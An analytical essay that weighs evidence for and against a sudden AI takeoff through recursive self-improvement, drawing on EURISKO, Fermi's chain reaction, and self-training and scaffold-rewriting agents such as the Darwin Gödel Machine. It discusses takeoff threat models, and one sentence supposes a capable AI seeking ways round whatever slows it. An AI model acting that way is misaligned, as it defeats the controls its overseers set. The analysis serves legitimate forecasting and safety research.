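The series is weak because it assumes that two units of improvement add only two units of work. A better researcher gets more done in every hour, rather than just working a couple of extra hours. Suppose each step requires ten times as much work as the last but also makes the system twice as productive. Each step then takes five times as long as the one before, and progress soon becomes very slow. If each step makes the system ten times as productive, every step takes the same time. If it makes the system twenty times as productive, each step takes half as long as the last. An exponential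 rise in the work required therefore prevents a takeoff only if productivity rises more slowly.

Hanson makes a broader version of the argument. Growth usually depends on dozens of factors, many of which speed each other up, yet the result is still ordinary exponential growth, with rare jumps to a faster rate. A model can produce explosive growth if it includes only two factors that help each other and omits everything else, including diminishing returns. For a takeoff to happen, the feedback loop would have to be much stronger than what he calls "contrary muting effects".

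He thought Yudkowsky's argument required an AI's capability to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude in about a week, which would mean doubling roughly every two and a half hours. Yudkowsky said this wasn't his claim. He expected an AI to take some years to reach a critical point, and then to improve by two to six orders of magnitude (still about 7 to 20 doublings) before it could build molecular machines.

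The same reasoning applies to companies, which reinvest their profits in research. In *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* (2023), Steve Newman imagines a firm that spends $10 million a year making widgets. It pays $5 million to develop a process that is 3% more efficient, which saves $300,000 a year, so it needs more than 16 years to recover the cost. If the process is obsolete after ten years, the firm recovers only $3 million of its $5 million, and k is 0.6. Even if every later project paid equally well, reinvesting all the savings would bring total research spending to only 2.5 times the original sum.

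But in a firm that spends $1 billion a year on widgets, the same 3% would save $30 million a year, and k would be far above 1. The return on a discovery depends on how widely its owner can use it. This favours a takeoff, because software costs almost nothing to copy. Newman replies that even companies like Apple and Google run into the limits of their markets. An AI might similarly run short of computing hardware or training data.

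### What the record can show

People have built many systems to improve themselves, and none has accelerated without limit. AM and EURISKO levelled off, and so does a compiler that recompiles itself. Newman adds feedback loops that nobody set up for self-improvement, such as teachers training the next generation of teachers and faster chips running the software that engineers use to design chips. Neither has led to an explosion. He also warns that an S-curve, which rises quickly and then flattens, looks exactly like exponential growth at first.

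A long run of plateaus is good evidence that the next system will level off, but much weaker evidence that all future systems will. Suppose 50 independent attempts have all levelled off, and that we began with no idea what share would take off. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, gives the next attempt a 1 in 52 chance of taking off. The same reasoning gives a chance of about one half that at least one of the next 50 attempts will take off.

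The calculation also assumes that future attempts will resemble past ones, so the result depends on which past systems are counted. A fair count includes every system that could use its improvements to find further improvements, whether or not it levelled off. Someone who doubts a sudden takeoff could inflate the count by adding programs that had no such feedback and were never going to take off, while someone who expects one could shrink it by deciding that any program that levelled off wasn't truly recursive.

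Even a list drawn up in good faith can mislead. Lenat wrote both AM and EURISKO and used many of the same ideas in them, so they aren't two independent attempts. Engelbart's project ended when the money ran out, so its end is weak evidence of where it would have levelled off. Neither of Lenat's programs was anywhere near as good as he was at designing programs. If a takeoff requires a system that is at least as good at this as its designers, a list of much weaker systems isn't a fair sample.

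Newman's most sweeping evidence is that the Earth still exists in its current form, so in billions of years no recursive process on it has spiralled completely out of control. This evidence has its own bias, because if such a process had destroyed everything, nobody would be left to record it.

Hanson compares a takeoff with the three big jumps in growth he recognises, which came with the first humans, farming and industry. Dozens of factors affecting growth have come and gone over the last few million years, but growth became much faster and stayed that way only three times. An AI's ability to change its own design would be one more factor, so he thinks it probably wouldn't cause another jump. Yudkowsky, who prefers to compare a takeoff with the origin of life and of human minds, complains that such arguments turn into "reference class tennis", in which everyone insists on a favourite analogy.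 Hanson answers that he relies on categories economists have already tested on other problems, and claims only that the three jumps are a "useful, if weak" guide.

That is a sensible way to choose between analogies, but it only partly supports the sceptics. Unlike the list of self-improving programs, Hanson's history includes three cases in which growth sped up enormously. It suggests that such jumps are rare but that another is possible. It better supports his doubts about a single dominant machine, because by his account the gains were more widely shared with each jump.

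### Lambert's lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, argues that current AI will not lead to a sudden takeoff in *Lossy self-improvement*, published in his newsletter Interconnects in 2026. He accepts that models have become central to building their successors. But he says a sudden takeoff would require that models can keep improving themselves, that each improvement leads to a bigger one, and that the process loses no efficiency as it goes. Lambert expects losses throughout the process, and thinks progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

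Whether the gains compound depends on how much is lost. Suppose that one unit of improvement would bring 1.2 more if nothing were wasted. If a quarter of that is lost, k is 0.9 and the gains eventually die out, but if only a tenth is lost, k is 1.08 and they compound. Lambert doesn't estimate k, but he says that loss and repetition increase as people put more computing power and more agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) into a problem. If he is right, k could start above 1 and later fall below it.

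One source of loss is that AI can automate only a narrow part of research. Agents are good at improving a single score, such as a model's test loss, which measures its errors on data it hasn't seen. But a better score doesn't guarantee a model that people find more useful. The best researchers also have to make many ideas work together without damaging what the model already does well. AutoML, which automates the search for better model designs and settings, caused great excitement during Lambert's doctorate from 2017 to 2022, but it never changed his job. He expects language models to do more than AutoML did, but not to replace top researchers soon.

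In the 2025 Interconnects essay *State of play of AI progress*, Lambert gives an example from his own work. His team added a small dataset meant to teach a model to follow instructions, and the model also got better at mathematics and reasoning, which Lambert calls a lucky find. An agent tuning the dataset only for instruction-following would have had no reason to look for those gains.

He wrote that essay in response to *AI 2027*, a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI makes AI research many times faster within a few years. In a long reply, a reader identified a gap in his argument. *AI 2027* assumes that AI will eventually beat people at the whole job of research, including the messy parts, and that getting there from superhuman programmers would take about five years of work without AI's help. The narrowness of today's agents is a good reason to expect that reaching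 that point will be difficult, but not that progress would stay slow afterwards.

Lambert's concern about running many agents in parallel would apply even then. He illustrates it with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. Suppose a project takes one worker 100 days, and 90 days of the work can be divided among any number of agents. The other 10 days of work must be done in sequence, perhaps because each experiment depends on the result of the last. Ten agents finish in 19 days and a hundred in just under 11. Ten thousand need slightly more than 10 days, so adding agents can never make the project more than ten times faster.

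Copies of one model also tend to have the same ideas. Suppose there are 100 good ideas and each agent comes up with one at random. Ten agents will find about 10 different ideas, a hundred will find about 63, and a thousand will find nearly all 100, so the last tenfold increase in agents adds only about 37 ideas. People are a bottleneck too. Lambert thinks a researcher gains a lot from running three or four agents, but that few people could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day.

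This is his strongest point, because even the fast forecast allows for it. According to the reader's summary, *AI 2027* describes 200,000 AI researchers, each working at 40 times human speed. They are equivalent to about 8 million working at human speed, yet they make research only about 25 times faster. Such steep diminishing returns still allow a very large speedup. They would prevent a takeoff only if the speedup from each generation of AI were too small to offset the growing difficulty of building the next.

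The remaining friction Lambert describes comes from money and office politics. Large experiments tie up expensive computers, and people decide who gets to use them. He thinks companies are unlikely to let AI systems use billions of dollars' worth of hardware as they like, though he admits that this would slow progress only a little. Managers could also reverse that choice, and competition would push them to give AI more computers if research run by AI became much more profitable than research run by people. In the 2025 essay, Lambert suggests watching how companies divide their computing power between research and serving customers. He says serving customers would be a far lower priority if a little more research really did bring very rapid progress.

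Lambert takes the general idea behind these frictions from Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft. Allen argued that the more science learns about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes, and he called this the complexity brake. The evidence in the passage Lambert quotes is that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. Patents are a poor measure of discovery, since their numbers also depend on the law and on what businesses think is worth the fee. Economists have found better evidence in studies of falling research productivity. But all of this evidence comes from research by people, who couldn't use their discoveries to redesign their own brains.

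## The view that plateaus below a threshold show little

Yudkowsky thinks this difference matters more than anything else in the history of innovation. Human brains kept much the same design while people developed farming, science and computers. An AI could use its gains to improve its own mind, so he expects it to advance much faster than any human economy has.

EURISKO looks like a counterexample, because it could use its discoveries to change itself and it still stopped.

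### Yudkowsky's reading of EURISKO

Yudkowsky took up the case in 2008, during his debate with Hanson. He thought EURISKO was more recursive than people or natural selection. People can learn better ways of thinking but can't rewire their brains, and natural selection improves animals without getting much better at selecting. EURISKO could edit its heuristics, including the ones that edited other heuristics. (It couldn't change everything, as its failed attempts on its own control loop showed.)

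Yudkowsky thought EURISKO's weakness was the quality of its changes. Some were undirected, like mutations, and the rest followed simple rules, such as generalising whatever had often succeeded. A program that changes itself in these ways searches the huge space of possible programs very slowly. EURISKO's improvements led to further improvements, but too few to bring k up to 1, even with Lenat removing the bad heuristics.

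Yudkowsky didn't find this surprising, because EURISKO never had human-level intelligence. He took its plateau to show how little a poor designer can do with access to its own design, which leaves open that a good designer might do far more.

Recursion, meaning improvement to whatever does the improving, is one of five reasons Yudkowsky gave for expecting intelligence to advance in jumps. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Cascades, Cycles, Insight* reprints short definitions of three others. In a cascade, one development makes more developments possible. In the original post, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky guesses that our ancestors got better at modelling themselves because they had got better at modelling each other. In a cycle, completing a process makes it happen more, as when a firm's profits pay for its expansion. An insight is a piece of information that makes many other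 problems easier. The fifth reason, "magic", is his name for abilities that nobody foresees, just as Victorians imagined flying machines but not molecular machines.

EURISKO had plenty of recursion, so recursion alone can't be enough. This makes an earlier answer of Yudkowsky's look incomplete. In his exchange with Hanson about Engelbart, he attributed much of the difference between human brains, which took over the world, and Engelbart's team, which didn't, to "recursivity". He meant the speed at which a competitor's output becomes a resource for it or changes its structure. Hanson said he wasn't sure he understood the term. EURISKO would score very highly on recursivity, but it dominated only a war game. Most of the difference must therefore come from insight.

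### Can anyone recognise insight in advance?

Yudkowsky uses "insight" to mean abstract knowledge that lets people move quickly through a large number of possibilities. A combination lock with four dials of ten digits has 10,000 combinations. Someone who discovers that each dial clicks at the right digit needs at most 40 tries. The same discovery works on every lock of that type, and it helps more when there are more dials. With ten dials, it cuts the maximum number of tries from ten billion to 100.

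But this defines insight by its results. If insight is whatever makes a search go well, then saying that EURISKO stopped because it lacked insight comes close to saying that it stopped because its search went badly. EURISKO also had some insight, since its nearly-extreme rule outlasted the change to Traveller's rules. Yudkowsky must mean that it had too little, but he doesn't say how much would have been enough.

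Hanson had pressed Yudkowsky on a similar point. He described an imaginary company, UberTool, that planned to improve its own tools in secret until it could dominate most industries, and asked what would convince an investor that it had even a tiny chance. Yudkowsky replied that UberTool would need an innovation on the scale of animal brains, human brains, farming and industry, though he thought farming set the standard too low. This answer is of little use to an investor, because people usually recognise an innovation of that size by its effects.

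A better test would measure insight separately from the outcome it is supposed to explain. Researchers could give a program an unfamiliar field and count how many candidates it tries for each useful one it finds, then do the same for a program that makes changes at random. If the first needs 50 candidates and the second needs 5,000, the first program's knowledge has made its search 100 times more efficient. The researchers could then repeat the comparison on the first program's changes to its own rules, and publish the results before anyone knew whether its gains would compound.

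Lenat's figures aren't enough to make this comparison for EURISKO, because he doesn't report how many interesting concepts a random generator would have found. But his best-supported explanation for the halt fits Yudkowsky's. Blind edits fail on long code, but length is much less of a problem for an editor that understands what the code does. Lenat's group supplied the understanding that the program lacked when they divided the heuristics into shorter pieces.

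Even a program with great insight into other subjects might have little insight into designing minds. People have less experience with designing minds than with almost anything else they do, as Yudkowsky acknowledged when he wrote about recursion in 2008. The diagnosis of EURISKO is plausible but untested.

### The Chicago pile

Yudkowsky's best argument that a plateau can mislead comes from the first human-made nuclear chain reaction. On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team ran a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in a rackets court at the University of Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other atoms or escape from the pile. Each new layer of bricks gave the neutrons more uranium to hit on their way out, which raised k, the average number of further splits that each split causes.

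Fermi had calculated that k would pass 1 between the 56th layer and the 57th. Before his team completed the 57th, they inserted rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons. They then pulled one rod out six inches at a time. As Yudkowsky describes it, the neutron level rose after each pull and then levelled off at a new steady value. Fermi then ordered the rod out another twelve inches and said that this time the level would keep climbing. With k at 1.0006, it doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, growing by a factor of about 16,000 before he shut the reaction down.

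The formula for total gain explains the plateaus. Uranium gives off a few neutrons without being hit, and each leads to a total of 1/(1 − k) neutrons, including itself. At k = 0.999, the neutron level settles at 1,000 times what it would be without a chain reaction. If k then rises by less than 0.2%, to 1.0006, the level never settles.

The reaction was slow enough to control because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of products left by earlier fissions. Without them, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If the prompt neutrons, which fission releases immediately, had given a k of 1.0006 on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. AI similarly has some gains that a system can use immediately, such as better software, and others that have to wait for a new chip factory. Yudkowsky's sudden takeoff requires the immediate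 gains alone to put k well above 1.

Fermi's pile shows that a plateau at one value of k sets no limit on what happens at the next. The plateaus were real, and someone who had seen only the graph of neutron levels would have had good reason to expect another. A sceptic therefore can't argue that self-improving programs will always level off simply because they always have.

But the pile is no evidence that AI has a threshold, and Yudkowsky says in a footnote that he isn't arguing by analogy. A heap of the same uranium without graphite to slow the neutrons would never sustain a reaction, however large it grew, and self-improving programs might be like that heap. Neutrons also don't get harder to produce as the reaction goes on, whereas a program that has found the easy improvements has to look for harder ones. And Fermi could predict when k would pass 1 because he understood uranium and neutrons,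 but nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence.

Yudkowsky points out another difference, which favours his side. A capable AI would look for ways round whatever was slowing it down, whereas a pile of bricks won't push the cadmium rod back out.

### The evidence from evolution

The pile shows only that a threshold is possible, so Yudkowsky needs other evidence that AI would cross one. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, his fullest attempt to provide that evidence, draws mainly on the evolution of the human brain and never mentions EURISKO or Lenat.

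Yudkowsky argues that each advance in intelligence was not ten times as hard as the last, because evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus*, an earlier ancestor, to *Homo erectus*. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, so if extra thinking had stopped being useful, brains would have shrunk as they became more efficient. Instead, they grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Natural selection achieved this without foresight and without using the new brains to design the next ones. If constant pressure from such a process gave steady gains, a designer that improves as it goes along should speed up.

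This is reasonable evidence against the claim that intelligence always requires exponentially more effort. It is much weaker evidence about what happens above the human level, where evolution has left no record. Yudkowsky admits that his choice of fossils is a great simplification. He also takes seriously the objection that humans owe much of their lead over chimpanzees to language, which let large populations build up knowledge, and that this advantage can be gained only once. He replies that other large one-off gains probably lie ahead, such as the ability to rewrite one's own source code, but this is a judgment he can't infer from the fossils.

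His general objection to extrapolating from trends comes from the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that a statistical pattern can break down when the conditions behind it change. Computer chips, for example, doubled in speed about every 18 months while human engineers designed them. A mind running a million times as fast as ours would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, so it would be odd to assume that it would still need 18 months to double chip speed. Similarly, the plateaus of weak programs are a pattern among weak designers, and it may not hold for strong ones. The objection is a good one, but it only removes a reason to doubt a sudden takeoff and isn't evidence of how quickly a strong designer would improve.

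### How capable would a system have to be?

Good's argument began with a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Yudkowsky thinks an explosion would need far less, because natural selection produced human intelligence without any ability to do computer science. It relied instead on an enormous number of attempts. By one estimate he cites, between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ organisms lived before humans evolved. Human researchers make far fewer attempts, but their attempts are far better.

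An AI somewhere in between might succeed by trying many more improvements than a human researcher would, even if it chose them less well, and using each success straight away in the search for the next. Yudkowsky also considers it possible that nothing much happens until an AI can do computer science. He suggests that mice would have trouble doing better than chance at modifying mice.

He sets an upper limit by imagining an AI with von Neumann's ability that runs very fast and explores more of computer science than all previous researchers. If that AI couldn't build anything better than itself, people couldn't either. He guesses that the threshold is well above an improved optimizing compiler or genetic algorithm (a program that evolves solutions by mutation and selection) and well below this AI. EURISKO, with its blind edits and simple rules, surely belongs near the bottom of that range.

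He adds that a design might cross the threshold without any new idea if someone ran it on vastly more computing power. That would be like adding more of the same uranium bricks. Now that EURISKO's code has turned up, anyone could test this on a small scale by running the program for the same length of time on a much faster computer. If it leveled off at the same point, that would suggest its limits had little to do with hardware.

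### The charge that nothing could refute the view

If every program that levels off must have been below the threshold, then no number of plateaus can count against the theory. Sceptics can protect their view in the same way, by saying of any rapid progress that the hard part is still to come. The essay *Underdetermination at the frontier* quotes a January 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that found this problem on both sides. The report was based on a workshop of AI researchers and policy experts. When a model struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, for instance, one side sees a lasting obstacle and the other sees poor software that someone will soon fix.

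Scientists often protect a theory in this way, and sometimes they are right to. The essay gives two examples from astronomy. When the orbit of Uranus didn't match Newton's laws, Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws and proposed an unseen planet, which turned out to be Neptune. He later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit with another unseen planet, Vulcan, but Vulcan doesn't exist, and Newton's theory was at fault. Astronomers could settle the question of Neptune by looking for the planet. The claim that EURISKO was below the threshold needs a similar check, such as a measurement of insight that doesn't rely on knowing that EURISKO stopped.

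The best reply to the charge is that a theory can be testable even if one kind of observation doesn't test it. For example, water that doesn't boil at 40, 60 or 80°C is no evidence against the theory that water boils at 100°C at sea level. But the theory would be wrong if an open pan of water at sea level stayed at 120°C without boiling. This test is possible because the theory specifies a temperature, whereas Yudkowsky gives only a wide range of abilities.

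Yudkowsky accepts the principle behind the charge, that anyone who has firmly reached a conclusion should be able to describe how the world would look if it were false. He wants each side of the takeoff debate to write down how returns depend on effort, and then say which of the possible curves history rules out. He proposes this as a research project and doesn't claim to have completed it. He also concedes that the appeal to "magic" seems impossible to defeat, which makes it insensitive to the facts, and says that his case should stand without it.

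We can infer from the paper what result would refute the view. The clearest case is a system at the upper limit, one that matches the best human AI researchers, thinks much faster, runs in many copies and can change its own design. If its gains died out before it got far beyond us, the view would be wrong. A lack of insight couldn't explain the plateau, because by assumption the system would have as much insight as the people who built it.

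The view also implies that slow, steady self-improvement should be rare. Yudkowsky predicts that a self-improving mind will usually either get stuck without outside help or start growing very fast. If many systems improved slowly for years, with no human help and no sign of speeding up, that would be strong evidence against his view. In 2013 he said that the part about getting stuck seemed to be coming true. The sceptics also predicted this, so it doesn't favour his view over theirs.

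A general halt at about human level would also be a problem for his view. He thinks improvement would suddenly have to become harder at exactly that point, for no known reason. His prediction that this won't happen is less secure than his others, because a system trained on human writing might well slow down once it has learned most of what people know. The training material would then be the cause of the slowdown, rather than anything about intelligence itself.

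The view could easily go back to fitting any result, as one passage from Yudkowsky shows. He imagines many simple systems going through long chains of self-improvement and all getting stuck at about the same level, below that of a mouse. Most people would call that a ceiling, but he suggests it might be a single hard step that evolution got past only by great luck, with easy progress after it. The first system to get past that step would then be the one to worry about. He doesn't put much confidence in the argument, and it would be worth taking seriously only if someone said beforehand what the step was and how a system might get past it.

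EURISKO could never have produced any result that the view rules out, so its plateau neither refutes nor supports the view. The record as a whole still has some value as evidence. Yudkowsky himself uses Laplace's rule to conclude that the next advance in AI is much less than 50% likely to start an explosion, although he thinks it far more likely that some advance will do so over the following decades. His most serious problem is practical, because the clearest test requires a system that is already at or above the supposed threshold. If he is right, people would learn the result too late to prepare for it.

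### Progress without recursion

In discussions published in 2021, Yudkowsky said that AI systems had needed much simpler designs than he expected and had improved quickly just from more computing power. He took this as evidence that he had been too close to Hanson's position in 2008. But it also meant that AI might reach or pass human level without recursive self-improvement, which he had thought such fast gains would require. He now found it more plausible that AI could stay for a while at impressive levels, short of superintelligence, before a sudden takeoff began.

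The remark weakens his earlier case more than he acknowledged. He had used recursion to explain why AI would improve so quickly, but AI improved quickly without much recursion. Much of that progress came from people spending more on computers, so it isn't evidence that k is above 1.

It also makes EURISKO's plateau less informative. EURISKO started with very little ability and had to improve through its own edits. A modern system starts its self-improvement with abilities its developers have already given it, so it may start close to the threshold, if there is one, or even above it.

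### Where the two views part

Both sides expect weak programs to level off. They disagree about four questions.

1. Do recent self-improving systems stop for the same reasons as AM and EURISKO? If much more capable systems still run into the same obstacles, it becomes harder to blame the early plateaus on weakness.
2. Does the ceiling belong to the method or to the problem? The threshold view expects better methods to go well past the old ceilings. Sceptics expect each new method to bring a smaller gain or to cost much more.
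3. Could anyone see a threshold from below it? If k rises measurably as systems become more capable, the threshold view makes predictions that people can check in time. If k gives no warning, plateaus tell us little about how close a takeoff is.
4. Is AI's part in AI research speeding progress up? Sceptics expect rising difficulty and other bottlenecks to absorb most of the help. On the threshold view, each generation of AI should eventually shorten the time needed to build the next.

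## Does recent self-improving AI stop for the same reasons?

Lenat's programs had very little knowledge and edited code without understanding it. A large language model is trained on a vast amount of human writing and can usually work out what code does. If a lack of knowledge and understanding stopped AM and EURISKO, self-improving systems built on language models should get further before they level off, and something else should eventually stop them.

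These systems can change their weights, their scaffold, or sometimes both. Self-training changes the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training and uses to produce its answers. The scaffold, which many recent papers call a harness, is the code around the model that gives it tools, memory and a procedure. An agent can rewrite its scaffold while the weights stay frozen. Self-training has often stalled after about three rounds. Agents that rewrite their scaffolds have kept finding gains for dozens of rounds, but it is harder to tell whether earlier gains help produce later ones.

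### Models that write their own questions

A model that trains on its own answers needs questions, and people can write only a limited number. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) describes a method that avoids this limit by giving one model two roles. A proposer writes reasoning problems at the edge of what a solver can do, and the solver trains on them. As the solver improves, the proposer learns to write harder problems.

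R-Zero is a system of this kind. According to *R-Diverse* (2026), it typically levels off or gets worse after three rounds, and its scores fall back towards those of the model it started from.

The paper attributes the plateau to a "diversity illusion", in which the proposer's questions look more varied than they are. One round's questions may differ from each other but repeat those of earlier rounds. Questions can also differ in wording while using the same skill. For example, one might ask how fast a train is going if it covers 120 km in two hours, and another how fast a tap is running if it fills a 120-litre tank in two hours. A solver that can answer one learns nothing from the other. *Vocabulary Dropout* reports that the proposer stagnates early, at about the time the solver levels off, and that the usual measures of variety in wording don't detect this stagnation.

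Fewer and fewer of the new questions improve the solver, so the hit rate falls as it did in AM. AM's late ideas, such as multiplying by 0, were obviously poor, whereas a proposer's repetitive questions may each look good.

R-Diverse tests this diagnosis by rewarding variety between rounds and between skills. Its scores rose in all five rounds, reaching 52.59, while R-Zero's collapsed. Lenat had the same kind of evidence for his code-length explanation, since changing the supposed cause changed the result. But five rounds are too few to show whether the new method removes the plateau or only delays it. Other groups are working on the same fault. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) cites a conference paper from the same year that calls it "iteration-collapse" and reduces it with novelty rewards.

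Some remedies add outside material. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) describes R-Few, which puts a small number of human-labelled examples in the proposer's prompt. This delays the plateau, but it pulls the questions towards topics people chose, and the system needs continuing access to labelled data. Another system, SPICE, has the model write questions about passages from a collection of documents. In both cases people supply some of the knowledge that keeps the loop going, so any gains are weak evidence of a high k.

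### The gap between generating and verifying

A solver also needs a way to identify which of its answers are right. Self-training can work without an answer key because checking is often easier than solving. A sudoku may take an hour to solve but only a minute to check. The generation-verification gap is how much better a system is at recognising good answers than at producing them. Self-training closes this gap by teaching the model to produce answers the verifier accepts.

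A made-up example shows why the gains shrink. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are right, 50% are wrong in ways the verifier detects, and 20% are wrong in ways it misses. The verifier removes the errors it detects, which leaves three right answers for every two wrong ones. Suppose also that each round of training moves the model halfway towards that mixture.

| Round | Right | Wrong, and the verifier notices | Wrong, and the verifier misses it | Gain in right answers |
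|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 50% | 20% | |
| 1 | 45% | 25% | 30% | 15 points |
| 2 | 52.5% | 12.5% | 35% | 7.5 points |
| 3 | 56.25% | 6.25% | 37.5% | 3.75 points |

Each round's gain is half the previous round's, because the verifier has fewer errors left to remove. The model never gets more than 60% right, however many rounds the researchers run. The errors that the verifier misses nearly double, because the model is trained on them as if they were good answers.

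A better verifier would raise the limit, so continued self-training depends on the verifier improving along with the model. Having the model check its own work doesn't guarantee this, even though both abilities are in the same weights, because a misunderstanding that leads it to a wrong answer can also lead it to approve that answer.

The evidence so far suggests that models assess their own reasoning poorly. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews earlier experiments. With Self-Refine, a 2023 method, models improved their drafts for only a few rounds. Later work found that models without outside feedback often did worse after revising their reasoning, and that reflection sometimes strengthened a mistaken belief. The review distinguishes poor self-assessment from model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models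 gradually lose the variety of the original data. Model collapse would happen even to a model with perfect knowledge of itself.

When there is no answer key, researchers can have the model answer a question many times and treat the most common answer as correct. This works poorly when the proposer looks for questions at the edge of the solver's ability, which are the ones that could teach it most. If the solver gets such a question right about half the time, its most common answer may well be wrong.

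*Vocabulary Dropout* suggests that this is why the method works less well here than in board games, where the rules determine who won. Questions in ordinary language have no comparable check.

### An agent that rewrites its own scaffold

Computer code is easier to check because a test suite can run it. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that uses such tests to improve itself. The agent starts with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. The model inside it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, stays the same while the agent rewrites the code around it.

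The system keeps an archive of every version that can still edit code. In each round it picks a version, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. That version reads the logs of its test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The system then tests the copy on a coding benchmark and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems from real software projects, had risen from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks that the system used to choose its best version, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The gain on the full benchmark is still large, but it is nearly a third smaller than the gain on the 50 tasks, either through luck or because the changes suited those tasks.

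The useful changes were mostly practical. The agent learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, to replace a particular piece of text, and to make several attempts and have a model choose the best. Some of these changes came after a drop in performance. In the line that led to the best SWE-bench agent, versions made in rounds 4 and 56 scored worse than their parents, and a system that kept only immediate improvements would have discarded them. Their descendants later beat every earlier version.

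The researchers chose to run the agent for eighty rounds, so the end of the run isn't evidence of a ceiling. But the frozen model clearly affected how much the new scaffold helped. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of 200 SWE-bench tasks and the improved agent solved 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the same change of scaffold raised the score only from 23% to 33%. An agent that can rewrite its scaffold but not its model can therefore stop improving because the model limits it.

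AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for discovering algorithms, also uses a language model to edit programs and an automatic evaluator to score them. Schmid reports in *Recursive Self-Improvement* that it found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the earlier method. It also made a piece of code used to train Gemini, Google's language model, run 23% faster. Schmid presents this as recursion, since a model is improving the code that trains it. But the feedback could be very small. If that code takes a tenth of the training time, the speedup shortens training by just under 2%.

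Schmid also gives figures for an agent that repeatedly edited the training code of a small language model. About 20 of its roughly 700 experiments (about 3%) produced changes that carried over. Together, these changes cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an older model, by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. But training a small model faster doesn't make the agent better at finding the next change.

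### Holding the improver fixed

Rising scores don't by themselves show recursion, because an outside programmer could also have improved a coding agent for 80 rounds. *Darwin Godel Machine* tests for recursion by comparing its system with a version in which the original agent made all the changes. In that version, the agents being changed could still improve, but they never made the changes themselves.

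This version gained in the early rounds and then tapered off quickly, while the full system reached higher scores on both benchmarks. At least some of the full system's changes therefore helped it make later ones. Lenat's totals for EURISKO could never show this. The researchers also tried a version without the archive, which always edited its latest working copy. It too did worse than the full system, because one bad change made every later change harder.

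The comparison shows that k was above zero, which is much easier than showing that it was above 1. Suppose an agent gains 10 points in the first half of a run. In the second half, the original improver would add 4 more, but the improved one adds 5. The first 10 points produced only one extra point, so k is 0.1. The full system beats the comparison, but its gains still die out because k is below 1.

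Part of the benefit may also have been a one-time gain. The original agent could only view and replace whole files, which is a clumsy way to edit a large program. A better editing tool helps with every later change, but once an agent has a good one, the next tool will probably help less.

The Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't edit part of its own improvement process, the human-written step that turns test results into an instruction for the next change (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, *Hyperagents*, 2026). It also relied on the fact that improving an agent is itself a coding task, so an agent that got better at writing poetry, for example, wouldn't get any better at rewriting its own code.

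The DGM-Hyperagents system puts the agent that does the task and the agent that makes the changes into one program that can edit both. The researchers first ran it on reviewing scientific papers and designing rewards for robots, then moved the resulting agents to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. The transferred agents were good at producing better graders, and nearly all of that benefit came from the part that makes changes. That part had learned, for example, to keep a lasting memory and to track each version's performance.

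This is better evidence of recursion than a rising score, because skill at reviewing papers can't explain it. The system had learned something about improving agents that was useful in another field. Zhang and colleagues say they haven't shown that the improvement speeds itself up. The language model, the tasks and the scoring stayed fixed. In the main experiments, the rule for choosing which version to build on also stayed fixed.

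Other findings suggest that the feedback is weak. *Harness Self-Evolution*, an online guide, summarises a 2026 study by Lin and colleagues of models that write updates to a scaffold. Models that wrote better updates didn't reliably benefit more from updates or do better on the underlying tasks. AlphaSignal's *10 Layers of Self-Improving Harness Stack* adds that using a stronger or weaker model to write the updates changed the results by at most 3.1 points. The benefit from an update varied much more, depending on the benchmark and the model that used the update.

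If much stronger models write only slightly better updates, making a system more capable won't improve its next update much. The Hyperagents result is consistent with this, because Lin and colleagues compared models of different general ability, whereas the improver in Hyperagents had built up its own tools for the job. Improving an agent may be a skill that a system has to develop separately from its general ability. If so, estimating k from general ability would be a mistake.

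### A stricter test of recursion

Even if a system gets better at improving itself, its gains can shrink because the remaining improvements are harder. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, proposes a test that takes this into account. A system shows "positive recursive gain" if it helps to produce its successor and the successor can then make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. Researchers can check the first condition by changing part of the system and seeing whether that affects how the successor is made. Sunehag counts a system as recursively improving only if it shows this gain over successive generations.

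Successive agents have to be compared on similar improvements, because a fixed target gets easier to reach as a system approaches it. Suppose an agent that scores 50% needs $100 of computing to reach 60%, while its successor starts at 58% and needs only $20. The successor has only 2 points to gain, so the fivefold drop in cost doesn't show that it improves more efficiently. If it would need $150 to gain 10 points, compared with its predecessor's $100, improvement has become more expensive.

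Sunehag therefore measures each improvement from the system that makes it. Let w(t) be the least work that generation t needs to improve on itself by a given amount. The test requires

**w(t + 1) < w(t)**

for the same amount of improvement, with the same evaluator, the same way of counting work and the same limit on outside information. This can't go on forever. If the first improvement takes 100 steps and every improvement takes at least one, the work can fall at most 99 times. To keep passing the test, the system must eventually make larger improvements or use more information.

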